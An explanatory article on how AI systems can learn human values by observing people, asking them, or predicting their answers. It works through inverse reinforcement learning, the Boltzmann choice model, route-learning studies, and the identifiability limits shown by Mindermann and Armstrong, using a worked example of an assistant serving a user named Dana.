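# Learning human values by observing people, asking them, or predicting what they would decide

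## What it means to learn values by observing, asking or predicting

Value learning means having an AI system try to infer what people want from evidence, instead of giving it a goal written by hand. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, argues in *What is ambitious value learning?* that even small errors in a written goal can lead to bad results, and that nobody is likely to avoid such errors just by thinking hard. An AI can learn by observation, using what people do or have written without the AI asking. It can also ask for feedback, meaning an answer, rating, correction or approval. Finally, it can use either kind of evidence to predict what a person would say, and act on that prediction without asking.

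The discussion under Shah's January 2019 post "Human-AI Interaction" touched on how much an AI should rely on each of these routes. A reader suggested that a robot should behave like a good secretary. If told to fetch an apple, it would check whether its owner meant the fruit or the computer, present its plan, and ask a day later whether the owner still wanted it. The reply was that these were good habits, especially for an AI with a narrow job, but that a superhuman system raised the question of how much it should infer and how much it should make sure to ask.

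For example, a household assistant runs errands for its user, Dana. At six o'clock, it must either order takeaway or buy ingredients for her to cook, but it does not know which she would prefer.

The assistant can watch Dana arrange her own dinners for some weeks and keep a record. This takes none of her attention, but the assistant is not much use in the meantime, and the record may mislead. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat every piece of behaviour as a choice from a set of options, and they warn that the observer often has to guess what the options were. If the shop had closed by the time Dana got home, her takeaway is no evidence about whether she likes to cook. But the assistant can observe much more than dinners, because people "leak" information about what they want, as Jeon and colleagues put it. A tidy row of shoes at the front door shows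 that somebody cared enough to arrange it, and Dana's well-stocked spice rack is evidence of the same kind.

The assistant can ask Dana. One question may settle tonight's dinner, but it interrupts her, and an assistant that asks about every dinner saves her little work. Her answer may also be less reliable than it sounds. *The Human at the Console*, a chapter of the online work *An Unverifiable World*, relays a claim by the psychologist Slovic that people often construct a preference when someone asks for it, so the wording and the options offered shape the reply. On the same evening, Dana might answer "Shall I order something nice?" differently from "Do you want to spend money on takeaway again?"

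The assistant can also predict Dana's answer and order the food. This requires none of Dana's attention, but errors are hard to notice, since she may eat the wrong dinner without comment and the assistant would never find out what she would have said. Here the assistant relies on a predicted decision, which is its estimate of what Dana would decide if asked. A made decision is one she has actually taken about the case at hand.

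### From Dana's choices to what she values

Researchers who study choices usually represent what a person wants with a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to each outcome or action, with higher numbers meaning more wanted. Inferring this function from observed behaviour is called inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). For Dana, suppose we know that one dinner is worth 1 more to her than the other, but not whether she prefers takeaway or cooking.

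People do not always take the option they value most, so the assistant also needs a model of how value turns into choice. The usual one is Boltzmann-rational choice, in which people choose better options more often, but not always:

P(option) = exp(β × value of the option) ÷ the sum of exp(β × value) over all the options

The parameter β (beta) measures how reliably the person picks the better option. When β is zero, the choice is random, and as β grows without limit, the probability that the person picks the best option approaches 1, as *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) explains. This rule is still the usual assumption in the field, and *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) calls it the standard model of human decision-making. With only two options, the rule reduces to the Bradley-Terry model from statistics, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from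 Human Feedback* (2023) explains, and the probability of each choice depends only on β and the difference in value between the options.

Jeon and colleagues derive the Boltzmann rule's exponential form by assuming that a person settles for options that are, on average, within a certain margin of the best. Of all the patterns of choice that fit this description, the Boltzmann rule has the maximum entropy, which means it assumes the least beyond that. A wider margin gives a lower β.

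Under the Boltzmann rule, the odds between two options don't depend on what else is available, which is implausible for real diners. Suppose Dana's odds of ordering in rather than cooking are 4 to 1. If a second restaurant opens that she considers interchangeable with the first, the weights become 4, 4 and 1. Her probability of ordering in then rises from 0.80 to 0.89, although her feelings about cooking have not changed. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* recommends looking for alternatives and mentions random-utility models, in which a random amount is added to each option's value and the person picks the option with the highest total. The Boltzmann rule is still good enough to show how the inference works.

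With β = 1.39, Dana is four times as likely to pick the better dinner as the worse one, because exp(1.39) is about 4. On a given evening, she orders takeaway with probability 0.8 if she values it more than cooking, and 0.2 if she values cooking more.

The assistant uses Bayesian updating to weigh the two hypotheses. It starts with some odds between them and, after each evening, multiplies the odds by the probability of Dana's choice under the takeaway hypothesis divided by its probability under the cooking hypothesis. If the odds start even, a takeaway on Monday multiplies them by 0.8/0.2, which makes them 4 to 1 for takeaway. Takeaways on Tuesday and Wednesday raise them to 16 to 1 and then 64 to 1, or a probability of about 98.5% that Dana values takeaway more. If she had cooked on Wednesday, the odds would have dropped back to 4 to 1. The result also depends on the starting odds. If the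 assistant had started at 9 to 1 in favour of cooking, because of the spice rack, the same three takeaways would have brought the odds to only about 7 to 1 for takeaway.

*Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) gave the general form of this calculation, for people who act over many steps and whose actions have uncertain results. To permit the multiplication, it assumes that the person is trying to get as much reward as possible, is not experimenting, and does not change their way of choosing over time. If Dana ordered in on Monday to try out a new restaurant, or on all three evenings because her cooker was broken, 64 to 1 is too high. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) relaxes the assumption that the way of choosing stays fixed. It assumes that people choose according to their current estimate of what is rewarding, and that this estimate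 gets closer to the truth over time. Dana's choices on her first evenings with a new cookbook would then show what she expected to like, which may differ from what she turns out to like.

Ramachandran and Amir also explain why the assistant should keep its odds instead of settling on the likelier hypothesis. The evidence typically fits more than one answer. In an example with only four situations, at least three quite different reward functions account for the same behaviour. Ramachandran and Amir prove that an AI loses least on average if it plans for the mean of the reward functions, each weighted by its probability. For Dana, the mean gap is zero before the first evening, so the assistant has no reason to prefer either dinner, and asking her would help it most then. After three takeaways the mean gap is 63/65, or about 0.97, in favour of ordering in. In their experiments, the method recovered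 rewards more closely than an earlier algorithm by Ng and Russell. But the choosers were simulated agents on randomly generated problems, so the experiments test the inference and provide little evidence about people.

Asking fits the same formula. When the assistant asks Dana "takeaway or cooking?", her reply is again a choice from a set, but this time the set is stated explicitly. The main point of Jeon and colleagues' paper is that one rule covers demonstrations, comparisons, corrections and even switching a robot off. A person who hits the off switch could have done nothing, so they have in effect compared what happens if the robot stops with what happens if it carries on.

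All these calculations assume that β is known. If β were 0.5, the same three takeaways would justify odds of only about 4.5 to 1. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) found that overestimating β is particularly harmful to an assistant's inferences.

### Three claims that are easy to run together

People arguing about value learning often shift between three claims without distinguishing them: that behaviour contains the information an AI needs, that an AI can predict people's decisions accurately, and that an accurate prediction may replace the decision. The example of Dana's dinners is enough to show how they differ.

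After three takeaways, the assistant is 98.5% sure that Dana values takeaway more than cooking, but its forecast for Thursday is much less certain. The probability that she orders in is 0.8 × 64/65 + 0.2 × 1/65, or 0.79, and observing more evenings can't raise it above 0.80. The assistant can therefore learn from her behaviour which dinner she values more and still mispredict one evening in five. If Dana cooks on those evenings by mistake, as the model assumes, the assistant serves her best by ordering takeaway every night. If she likes to cook now and then, the model counts part of what she wants as error.

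Accurate prediction does not require knowledge of her values either. Suppose Dana orders noodles every Thursday. The assistant can predict next Thursday's order almost perfectly without knowing whether she loves noodles or has a late meeting that leaves her too tired to cook. A commenter on *What is ambitious value learning?* made the general point that many different goals are consistent with the same observed actions. The reason for Dana's order matters if the meeting moves to Tuesday, because she would probably keep ordering noodles on Thursdays only if she loves them.

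Suppose the assistant predicts Dana's decisions correctly 99 times in 100, and the question is whether to invite her brother, whom she has not spoken to for years. If the assistant predicts that she would say yes and sends the invitation, Dana has not invited her brother, even if the prediction is correct, and both of them could reasonably mind. Few people would mind if the assistant reordered washing-up liquid based on a prediction. Accuracy is not always necessary either, because Dana can say "you choose" to an assistant that guesses badly. Whether a prediction may stand in for a decision therefore depends partly on whose decision it is, and greater accuracy does not change whose decision it is.

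### Ambitious and narrow value learning

How far each method can go depends on how much of a person's values the AI is supposed to learn. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, described two extremes in *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning*, an essay on Arbital. In ambitious value learning, the AI learns a person's preferences over very long-term outcomes well enough to keep pursuing them if the person died tomorrow, possibly through subgoals the person would never have chosen. In narrow value learning, the AI learns the subgoals the person is pursuing now, such as scheduling an appointment.

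Shah's *What is narrow value learning?* defines narrow methods a little differently, as those that produce wanted behaviour within some domain but aren't expected to carry over to unfamiliar circumstances. Domains then form a scale, with an algorithm that works out what food someone likes near one end and one that determines a person's life goals and helps to achieve them near the other. Dana's dinner is therefore about as easy as value learning gets. According to Shah, nearly all work on preference learning, including most IRL, aims at narrow value learning, so its successes are weak evidence about ambitious value learning.

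Ambitious value learning is difficult even in theory. Shah considers the case where computing power and data are unlimited, and the data could include what a person does in any simulated surroundings with false memories of the life that led there. A commenter objected that someone with different memories would be a different person with different values. Shah answered that anyone who believes this has good reason to give up on finding a person's one true utility function (in effect, the reward function for everything) by any method.

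A few weeks of watching Dana may be enough to learn what she wants for dinner, because the choice recurs daily, a mistake spoils only one meal, and she can complain. None of this is true when the question is how an AI should arrange her old age, or what her city should become after technologies that nobody has seen yet. Shah notes that people have not yet developed the criteria they would use to judge such situations. Observation cannot uncover criteria that don't exist yet, and asking Dana may only prompt her to make some up. Partly for this reason, he argues that an AI with narrow values that acts alone over a long period must keep receiving feedback.

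### Five views

There are five competing views on when an AI should observe people, ask them or predict their answers. The view most optimistic about data is that observing people supplies most of what is needed, since much of what they do and write already reflects what they care about. Critics of this view say that behaviour alone cannot show what people want, because different mixtures of wants and errors produce the same behaviour. Others would have the AI ask whenever the answer is worth the trouble of asking. Arbital gives the simple example of a delivery robot that is unsure whether its user wants a parcel at home or at the office and has only 60% confidence in its best guess. Christiano has proposed a scheme in which an accurate prediction of a person's answer can replace the answer itself, provided that the AI really does consult the person in a few randomly chosen cases. Some hold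 that certain decisions count only if people make them. The reader with the secretary-like robot raised this worry too, describing how the robot discovers that its owner's deepest wish is to write a novel and hands over the finished book.

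## The view that observing people supplies most of what is needed

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, set out the best-known version of this view in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. Like Shah, Russell distrusts hand-written goals, because people can seldom state what they want completely and correctly. His article *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* repeats the three principles that the book offers instead. The machine's only objective is to realise human preferences, it starts out uncertain what they are, and "the ultimate source of information about human preferences is human behaviour".

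Russell uses "behaviour" broadly enough to include writing a book, so a machine that reads the book can learn about its author's preferences and about people's preferences in general. Answering a question is behaviour too, and Russell wants machines to ask when they are unsure. But people have already done and written far more than they could tell a machine by answering questions. Much of this record also shows how other people reacted. For example, a newspaper report of a theft is evidence of what the thief wanted and of what other people thought about the theft.

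Many proposals for giving an AI good values require large amounts of expensive human feedback. Alignment researchers call such extra costs and delays an "alignment tax", and a developer in a race may be unwilling to accept them. In *New year, new research agenda post*, alignment researcher Charlie Steiner claims that this tax would be tiny if researchers knew how to model people properly, because an AI could then learn about people mainly from the data it uses to learn about everything else. Given the right kind of AI, he expects learning human values to be only a small fraction as hard as learning about the whole world.

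Steiner also says that nobody yet knows how to do this. In his sketch of a solution, the AI generates a huge number of models of the world, each including a claim about what somebody values. One model might include the claim that Charlie likes dancing and the prediction that today he will eat, take the bus and then dance. Rules give each model a score based on how well it predicts and how simple it is. People also label a few scenes, for example marking one of Charlie dancing as good, and models that agree with the labels score higher. The AI then uses the best models to work out how people would want it to model them. For example, modeling a smoker as someone who wants cigarettes may predict their behavior well, but the smoker may want the AI to treat the craving as an addiction. Observation supplies nearly all the data in this scheme, but people must supply the labels and the starting rules.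 Steiner lists the choice of rules among the unsolved problems.

Rohin Shah, who summarised Russell's book for the Alignment Newsletter, thinks that a model linking behaviour to preferences will be extremely hard to get completely right. People are nearly always in the middle of some plan, itself part of a larger plan, and they never think of most of the things they could do. Shah was not considering whether to become a fireman while he wrote the summary, so his continuing to write is little evidence of whether he would enjoy being one. He adds that the model may not have to be completely right if a machine that is unsure of its goal lets people switch it off and correct it, but he is not convinced that this is enough.

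### From recorded routes to a reward function

Driving avoids much of this difficulty, because a map shows the available routes and the driver's goal is usually just to get somewhere. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues used driving to develop a form of IRL that many later projects have adopted, in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2008). They describe each route by its features, such as miles on fast roads or number of left turns. Each feature has a weight, and a route's reward is the weighted sum of its features. They assume that drivers choose between whole routes by the Boltzmann rule, with β absorbed into the weights.

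The learner must find the weights. Suppose Dana has three ways to drive to work, and the assistant records 20 trips.

| Route | Minutes | Turns | Trips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main road | 12 | 2 | 10 |
| Back streets | 10 | 6 | 5 |
| Ring road | 15 | 1 | 5 |

Dana's average trip takes 12.25 minutes and has 2.75 turns. The learner starts with both weights at zero, which makes the three routes equally likely and predicts an average of 12.33 minutes and 3 turns. Dana spends less time and makes fewer turns than predicted, so the learner lowers both weights, recalculates the probabilities and compares the averages again. It repeats these steps until the predicted averages match the observed ones, which happens when both weights are about −0.35. An extra turn therefore deters Dana as much as an extra minute.

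The assistant can now predict Dana's choices on roads she has never driven. If one route to the airport takes 20 minutes with 10 turns and another takes 26 minutes with 2 turns, it predicts a two-in-three chance that she will choose the slower one. Being able to make such predictions is the main reason to infer a reward function rather than copy what Dana does. *Aligning Robot and Human Representations* (2023) explains that a machine which copies people also copies their mistakes and copes badly when conditions change. Learning a reward captures why the behaviour was desirable, which helps in new situations, but it requires a lot of data and an assumption about how people choose.

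A real road network has so many routes that many patterns of driving would produce the same averages. Ziebart and colleagues choose the pattern with maximum entropy, which favours no route more than the averages require. This still does not establish Dana's true weights, because different weights can explain the same trips, an objection that the next section takes up. But a learner that matches her averages does as well as Dana by her own standards, whatever her weights are, so it does not need to know them. For example, if she minds a minute three times as much as a turn, the weighted total of minutes and turns for her trips averages 3 × 12.25 + 2.75 = 39.5, and so does the learner's. The guarantee requires that the features include everything she cares about. If she takes the main road because it passes her mother's house, and no feature records this, the assistant may still do well on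 her commute but choose the wrong route to the airport.

Ziebart and colleagues tested the method on 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, whose cabs recorded over 100,000 miles of driving in 12 weeks. Given the start and end of a trip, the model's most likely route shared 78.8% of its distance with the one the driver took, compared with 72.4% for the fastest route. The gap was wider on a stricter measure, with the model matching at least 90% of the distance on 53% of trips and the fastest route doing so on 43%. The drivers' behaviour therefore contained information beyond a wish to save time, but assuming that they took the fastest route would have predicted most of what the model got right.

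### Route planning in Google Maps

Fifteen years later, Barnes and colleagues at Google used the same approach for roads all over the world. In *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023), they trained on 110 million trips and called their project the largest published study of IRL in a real-world setting. Comparing every possible route at this scale takes too much computation, so their method compares alternatives for the next few road segments and assumes that the driver takes the best available route after that. The method was most accurate when it looked ten segments ahead, and with that setting it trained 70% faster than the 2008 method. Barnes and colleagues suggest that people may plan similarly, thinking about nearby choices in detail and approximating the rest.

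They compared the learned rewards with a hand-written rule that combined predicted travel time with penalties engineers had tuned for things like U-turns and unpaved roads. For cars, the suggested route exactly matched the driven one on about 43% of trips with the hand-written rule and 50% with the learned rewards, which the paper reports as a relative gain of 15.9%. For mopeds and scooters, tested in fewer cities, the share rose from about 45% to 56%, a relative gain of 24.1%. These gains support Russell's complaint about written objectives, since the engineers knew roughly what drivers dislike and still did worse than a system that inferred it.

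Some of what the system learned would have been hard to find out by asking. In Nottingham, the map marked a useful road as private because it had a gate, but the gate was never closed and drivers went through. The system learned to send people that way too. An engineer would have had to know about the gate to ask about it.

Still, half of the car trips did not match the suggestion. Exact matching is a demanding test, but the overlap between the two routes, a gentler measure, rose only from 0.69 to 0.72. The data also came from people who had navigation switched on. Some of them were presumably following the app's suggestion, and in that case the data partly reflect what the app told them to do. Barnes and colleagues acknowledge that their system will learn some rewards that don't reflect what users want, because they could not remove every poor route from the data. They also found that rewards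 learned in one region predicted routes less well in others, which they attribute to local preferences.

### What the state of a room reveals

An assistant that arrives too late to watch people can still learn what they value from the state of their surroundings. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) describes a robot that Alice has told to go to a purple door. A vase stands in the way, and Alice forgot to tell the robot not to break it. But Alice has been walking around the room for some time and the vase is still intact, so the robot can infer that she has probably been avoiding it.

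An intact vase is stronger evidence that Alice cares about it if she has had more chances to break it. Suppose she would knock it over on half of her trips across the room if she didn't care. The chance that it would survive five trips is then 1 in 32, whereas it would almost certainly survive if she were careful. Finding it intact therefore multiplies the odds that she cares by about 32. A carpet would look much the same whether or not she liked walking on it, so we learn little from its condition. Jeon and colleagues describe a case where a carpet does help. If people could have reached their goal either over the carpet or by a paved path, and the carpet is untrodden, they have probably been keeping off it on purpose.

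Shah and colleagues' algorithm generalises this reasoning. For each possible reward function, it considers all the paths Alice could have taken and calculates how likely they were to produce the room as the robot finds it. It then chooses the reward function that makes this state most likely, and the robot combines it with Alice's instruction. In small simulated worlds, the robot avoided the vase and also took on tasks that nobody had given it. When it found two apples in a basket near some trees, it harvested more. When it found a toy train running and one of two batteries gone, it inferred that Alice wanted the train to run and put in the remaining battery. Under two simpler methods, one that penalises changes and one that penalises changes the robot cannot undo, the robot did not harvest the apples, and it let the train run down when the instruction did not mention it.

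The algorithm failed when the vase was far from any route that Alice would have taken. The vase would have survived whether or not she cared about it, so finding it intact gave no evidence either way, and the robot walked through it. The robot did better when it didn't know where Alice had started, because it considered routes that would have taken her past the vase. Shah and colleagues point out a more serious version of this problem. People want the atmosphere to contain oxygen, but they did not put it there, so an AI that learns only from the results of human effort would not discover that they want it. This hardly matters for a household robot, but it could matter for a more capable system.

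The robot in these experiments also had an exact model of its environment and features chosen by the researchers, neither of which it would have in a real house. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (2021) removed much of this help by training a system to simulate backwards from the present. The system performed fairly well with simulated robot bodies after seeing only a few states that a skilled controller had produced. Even so, the paper concludes that the state of the environment cannot fully replace other information about the reward. The state seems most useful for learning what a robot should leave alone, because nobody could list everything in a house that they want kept intact.

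### Values learned from text

The most important argument for this view has since come from language models. A model learns to predict an enormous amount of text, including diaries, complaints, court judgments and advice to friends. To predict these well, it has to learn a good deal about what people want, regret and disapprove of. Supporters add that developers need very little further data to make the model act on what it has learned. If they are right, Steiner's hope of learning values easily from ordinary data has partly come true.

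This view involves two claims, one about what a model knows and the other about what it does. Somebody could know exactly what Dana values and use that knowledge to rob her. Measurements of how much developers have to add after pretraining, the first stage of training, mostly concern what the model does.

Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) make the most precise of these measurements in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*. They ask how short a program with access to a language model can be and still reach a given score on a task. The program has to contain any extra training data, prompts or changes to the model that it uses, so its length measures how much information someone must add. For some tasks, 151 kilobytes, about the size of a single picture, was enough for strong performance.

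But models that had only been through pretraining typically needed programs of megabytes or gigabytes to reach their best scores, and further training by the developer cut this to kilobytes. The measurement also leaves out the work of finding the program, which can be far larger than the program itself. More importantly, the tasks were mathematics, translation and following instructions, and Vergara-Browne and colleagues use the word "adapting" to avoid confusion with alignment in the safety sense. Their results show that a small program can be enough to draw out an ability a model already has, which may or may not hold for knowledge of values.

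*Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) recovered most of the performance gained from alignment training by adjusting only how the original model turns its internal calculations into words. The original and trained models differed most in roughly the first ten tokens (words or pieces of words) of a reply. This supports the claim that a small change can make a model behave much better. But a change that mainly affects how replies begin is weak evidence that the model will act on good values throughout a long task.

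Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, studied values more directly. They asked models 550 questions on topics such as immigration and abortion, and had another model classify each answer as supporting, neutral or opposed. They then trained the same pretrained models on different sets of example conversations. Training one small Llama model on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with a chatbot, raised its average probability of a neutral answer on immigration by 38 percentage points, mostly within the first tenth of training. Training the same model on Alpaca instead, a set of machine-written tasks, raised that probability by only 1 point, but raised the probability of an answer supporting immigration by 15. Later training on people's preferences between answers usually changed little, because the preferred and rejected answers expressed nearly the same values.

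A supporter can find encouragement in these results, which show that a modest amount of data sets the values a model expresses. But the same model readily took on different values from different data, so pretraining had not settled which it would express. The neutral answers may not reflect people's views, since Bhatia and colleagues think they probably came from GPT-3.5, the chatbot in the WildChat conversations, which tended to avoid taking sides. Their experiment also tests models' answers about immigration, and a model that gives the right answer might still act differently when given a task.

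Making good behaviour reliable may take much more data. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (2026) cites several recent studies in which large sets of artificial examples, introduced before the usual later training, made models more robustly aligned. For its own experiments, it generated 5,000 prompts for each of 66 values. These datasets are small compared with pretraining data, but they make it doubtful that a few kilobytes would be enough for values.

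The claim about knowledge therefore rests mainly on the general argument that a model must understand people to predict what they write. The argument is good, because a letter of apology would be hard to predict without knowing what people feel guilty about. But Steiner warns that a model that imitates human writing does not separate what people value from what they happen to think. People want a cure for cancer but don't know which steps would lead to one, so a model that judged plans as they do might reject the right steps.

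### Inferring values from other values

No record of what people do and write will cover every situation an AI meets. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, the philosopher Paul de Font-Reaulx (2025) argues that an AI can often work out what people would want in a new situation, because people value many things as means to other things. He has never met Emmanuel Macron's cousin, but he is confident that the cousin doesn't want a scorpion in the bedroom tonight, because the cousin probably wants to stay healthy.

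In De Font-Reaulx's formula, an outcome's value to a person is what it is worth for its own sake plus the difference it makes to other things the person cares about. In his example, Miriam gets a flu vaccine. Suppose having the flu is worth −100 to her and she believes the vaccine cuts her risk from 10% to 4%. Being vaccinated is then worth −4 − (−10) = 6 to her, even if she gets nothing else from it. If she were already immune, the vaccine would be worth nothing to her. An AI that knows why she wants the vaccine can predict that she would welcome a new nasal spray with the same effect. De Font-Reaulx argues that ordinary IRL would miss this because it would probably treat being vaccinated as rewarding in itself.

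He thinks the argument extends to catastrophes that have never happened. Nobody has lived through the end of civilisation, but everyone can predict that Miriam would oppose it, since it would destroy nearly everything she cares about. This is a persuasive answer to the worry that an AI would need to see people react to every disaster before learning to avoid it.

Catastrophes are an unusually easy case, though, because they would set back almost all of a person's goals. Suppose a new drug would let Dana live without sleep. She would have more time for her friends but lose her Sunday mornings in bed and perhaps her dreams. The AI would need to know how much each of these matters to her, and whether she would find a life without sleep objectionable in itself. It cannot use means-to-ends reasoning to work out how much something new matters for its own sake. The Google Maps results suggest that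 learned trade-offs can also transfer poorly, even from one region's roads to another's.

The formula also uses the person's beliefs about what causes what, and Dana may have none about a drug that nobody has taken. When her beliefs are wrong, the AI has to choose between what she wants and what she would want if she knew better. De Font-Reaulx leaves open whether an AI should help someone smoke if they do so only because they falsely believe it is nearly harmless. He treats the judgements someone would make if they encountered an outcome as their values. This is a problem for the most unfamiliar outcomes because, as Shah points out, people have not yet developed the standards by which they would judge them. De Font-Reaulx also assumes that the AI already aims to satisfy the values it infers, so his argument concerns only what the AI can know.

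### What observation costs in privacy

To watch Dana, the assistant needs access to her life. Ziebart and colleagues noted that a system like theirs could warn drivers about traffic ahead without asking where they were going, and could turn on the heating before they got home. A companion paper, *Navigate Like a Cabbie* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008), used the same taxi trips to predict a driver's next turn, whole route and destination. Anyone else who obtained such a system could use it to find out where Dana was going and when her house would be empty.

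Removing names from the data reduces the danger, and Barnes and colleagues used trips from which Google had removed identifying details. Strict privacy requirements still prevented them from publishing the trips, so outside researchers cannot repeat the analysis on the same data. Anonymous trips also have limited use for learning what one person wants. They can show what drivers in Nottingham prefer, but an assistant meant to learn Dana's values has to know which trips are hers. Barnes and colleagues suggest personalised routes as a next step, which would require linking trips to individuals again.

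The problem is worse inside a home. To learn from a spice rack or a row of shoes, the assistant has to look around, and it will also see Dana's medicines, her unopened bills and any overnight guests, who never agreed to be observed. When the assistant asks a question, Dana at least knows what it is asking about and can refuse to answer, but she may never learn what it has inferred from watching her.

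## The view that behaviour alone cannot show what people want

The assistant's inference from Dana's three takeaways assumed that her reliability, β, was 1.39 and that one dinner was worth exactly 1 more to her than the other. Suppose the assistant knows neither number, but has watched her long enough to know that she orders takeaway on 80% of evenings. Under the Boltzmann rule, this fixes only the product of β and the gap in value between the two dinners, at about 1.39. Many pairs of numbers have that product, and the right way to help Dana depends on which pair is correct. In the table, one unit of value is what £5 is worth to Dana.

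| Explanation | β | Value of takeaway minus cooking | Chance of takeaway | Best help | Best help if delivery costs £7.50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild preference for takeaway, fairly reliable | 1.39 | +1 | 80% | Order | Buy ingredients |
| Strong preference for takeaway, less reliable | 0.69 | +2 | 80% | Order | Order |
| Preference for cooking, usually chooses against it | −1.39 | −1 | 80% | Buy ingredients | Buy ingredients |

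A negative β describes someone who chooses the worse option more often than the better one. For example, Dana might sincerely prefer to cook, and be glad whenever she does, but come home tired on most evenings and reach for her phone. All three explanations predict the same behaviour, so the assistant cannot learn which is right by watching more evenings.

### Why the simplest explanation may be wrong

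In 2018, Mindermann and Armstrong proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that a version of this problem arises for any behaviour, not only for dinners or the Boltzmann rule. They model a person as a reward function, R, which represents what the person wants, and a planner, p, which turns those wants into actions and includes every bias and lapse. The planner and reward function together produce the person's policy, π, which lists what the person does in each situation, so p(R) = π. The observer must infer p and R from π. Mindermann and Armstrong assume, in the observer's favour, that it already knows the whole policy and exactly how the environment works.

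Even then, any reward function fits the behaviour, because it can be paired with a planner that ignores it and outputs what Dana actually does. With nothing to rule out such planners, the assistant could be badly wrong. Mindermann and Armstrong use an earlier theorem about corrupted rewards to show that, whatever the assistant does, it cannot exclude a reward function under which its loss is at least half the largest possible, where loss is measured against the best it could have done.

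Scientists face a similar difficulty all the time, since infinitely many curves pass through any set of points, and they usually deal with it by choosing a simple curve. A planner that ignores what Dana wants looks contrived, so we might hope that a preference for simplicity would get rid of it. Mindermann and Armstrong's main result is that it does not. They measure the complexity of a planner and reward function by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs both, and they show that three absurd accounts of a person are about as simple as any account can be:

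- Dana wants nothing. Every outcome is worth zero to her, and her planner outputs her behaviour anyway.
- Dana is perfectly rational, and what she wants is to do exactly what she does. Each action she takes earns 1, every other action earns 0, and she always picks the action that earns most.
- Dana is perfectly irrational. Each action she takes costs her 1, every other action costs nothing, and she always picks the worst.

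The three absurd accounts are simple because each can be built by adding two short instructions to the shortest program that outputs a planner and reward function consistent with Dana's behaviour. The first instruction runs the planner on the reward function, which gives her policy. The second turns that policy into one of the absurd accounts. For example, "give 1 to whatever the policy does and 0 to everything else" produces the reward function of the perfectly rational Dana. These instructions stay the same length however complicated she is, so no account of her can be simpler than the absurd ones by more than a few lines of code.

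The true account of Dana can be altered in a similar way. If we reverse the sign of everything she values, and add an instruction for the planner to reverse the signs again before it plans, the two reversals cancel out and the account predicts exactly the same behaviour. An account on which she wants the opposite of everything she really wants is therefore about as simple as the true one.

These accounts would lead an assistant to do very different things. If it thinks Dana wants nothing, anything it does is as good as anything else. If it thinks she is perfectly rational, it will copy her, including her mistakes. If it thinks she is perfectly irrational, it will try to stop whatever she does.

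Mindermann and Armstrong also conjecture that the true account is much more complex than the absurd ones. An accurate planner would have to include the size of each of Dana's biases. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account would also have to separate the errors from the other oddities, and people disagree about which are errors. When Slovic and Tversky argued with subjects about which choice between gambles was rational, some subjects changed their minds.

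The proof applies only to "reasonable" programming languages, because somebody could invent a language in which the true account of Dana is a single symbol. Explanations that are "about as simple" as each other could also differ enough to matter. If each extra bit of program halves an explanation's probability, an explanation ten bits shorter than its rival is about 1,000 times more probable. But nobody has given a reason to expect the true explanation to be shorter than its reversal, and an instruction to find the largest number is no shorter than one to find the smallest.

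To choose between the accounts, an AI needs some assumption about what people want, or about how they go wrong, that it cannot get from their behaviour. Mindermann and Armstrong call such assumptions normative, and compare the problem to Hume's argument that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is. They note that people judge each other's wants and mistakes every day and often agree, so people must share some of these assumptions. They think a few of them, combined with plenty of data, may be enough.

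A supporter of learning from observation could answer that a language model will learn these assumptions from its training text, which shows how people interpret each other, as when somebody remarks that a friend bought a coat on impulse. This seems right, and it makes the theorem much less alarming. But treating those interpretations as correct about what Dana wants is itself a normative assumption, though an attractive one. People's interpretations also differ: Mindermann and Armstrong cite research in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour.

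### When the model of a person is slightly wrong

In practice, people always make some assumptions when they ask an AI to infer values. But *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* points out that the true relationship between preferences and behaviour is much more complex than the Boltzmann rule or any other common model. This raises the question of how much harm a false assumption does.

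Behaviour can reveal a lot about what people want when their errors have a pattern. The AI researchers Steinhardt and Evans describe somebody who has nine days to finish a tedious task, such as writing a paper, and leaves it until the ninth. A fully rational person would do it on the first day or not at all. Psychologists often explain such delays by hyperbolic discounting, in which people divide the value of anything d days away by 1 + kd, where k measures their impatience.

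Suppose k is 1, doing the work is worth −1 to her on the day she does it, and the finished paper is worth 2.4 to her on the following day. Working today is worth −1 + 2.4/2 = 0.2, while working tomorrow is worth −1/2 + 2.4/3 = 0.3, so she puts it off. The next morning the sums are the same and she puts it off again. On the last day she can't postpone it any longer, so she does the work, because 0.2 is better than the 0 she would get from doing nothing. She puts the work off for eight days even though she values the paper more than twice as much as she dislikes the work.

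Steinhardt and Evans compared two programs that inferred her preferences from her behaviour. One allowed only for random errors. After six days, it gave a very high probability that finishing the paper was worth less to her than the effort required. When she finished on the ninth day, its estimate of how much she cared ended up only slightly higher than at the start, because it could explain the whole episode only as noise. The other program also allowed for hyperbolic discounting, and it never gave a high probability that she didn't care.

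Choosing the model that predicts best may not catch such mistakes. Suppose somebody does boring work for 99 days to reach a goal on the hundredth. A model on which she enjoys boring work predicts her behaviour correctly on 99% of days. A model that includes her goal but gets some details of her plan wrong could easily score lower, and a developer who kept the better predictor would then have the wrong account of what she wants. The mistake would show only when a shortcut to the goal appeared and she took it. Steinhardt and Evans recall that linguists expected language models built around the tree structure of grammar to beat models that treated a sentence as a string of words, but the word-string models did better.

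More data would help with some of this. Rohin Shah, who republished the essay, observed in an accompanying note that several of the problems it raises are practical. For example, internet companies often have brief records of many people and few long records of one person, which makes long-term plans hard to see. An observer who knew what a person would do in every situation would not have this problem.

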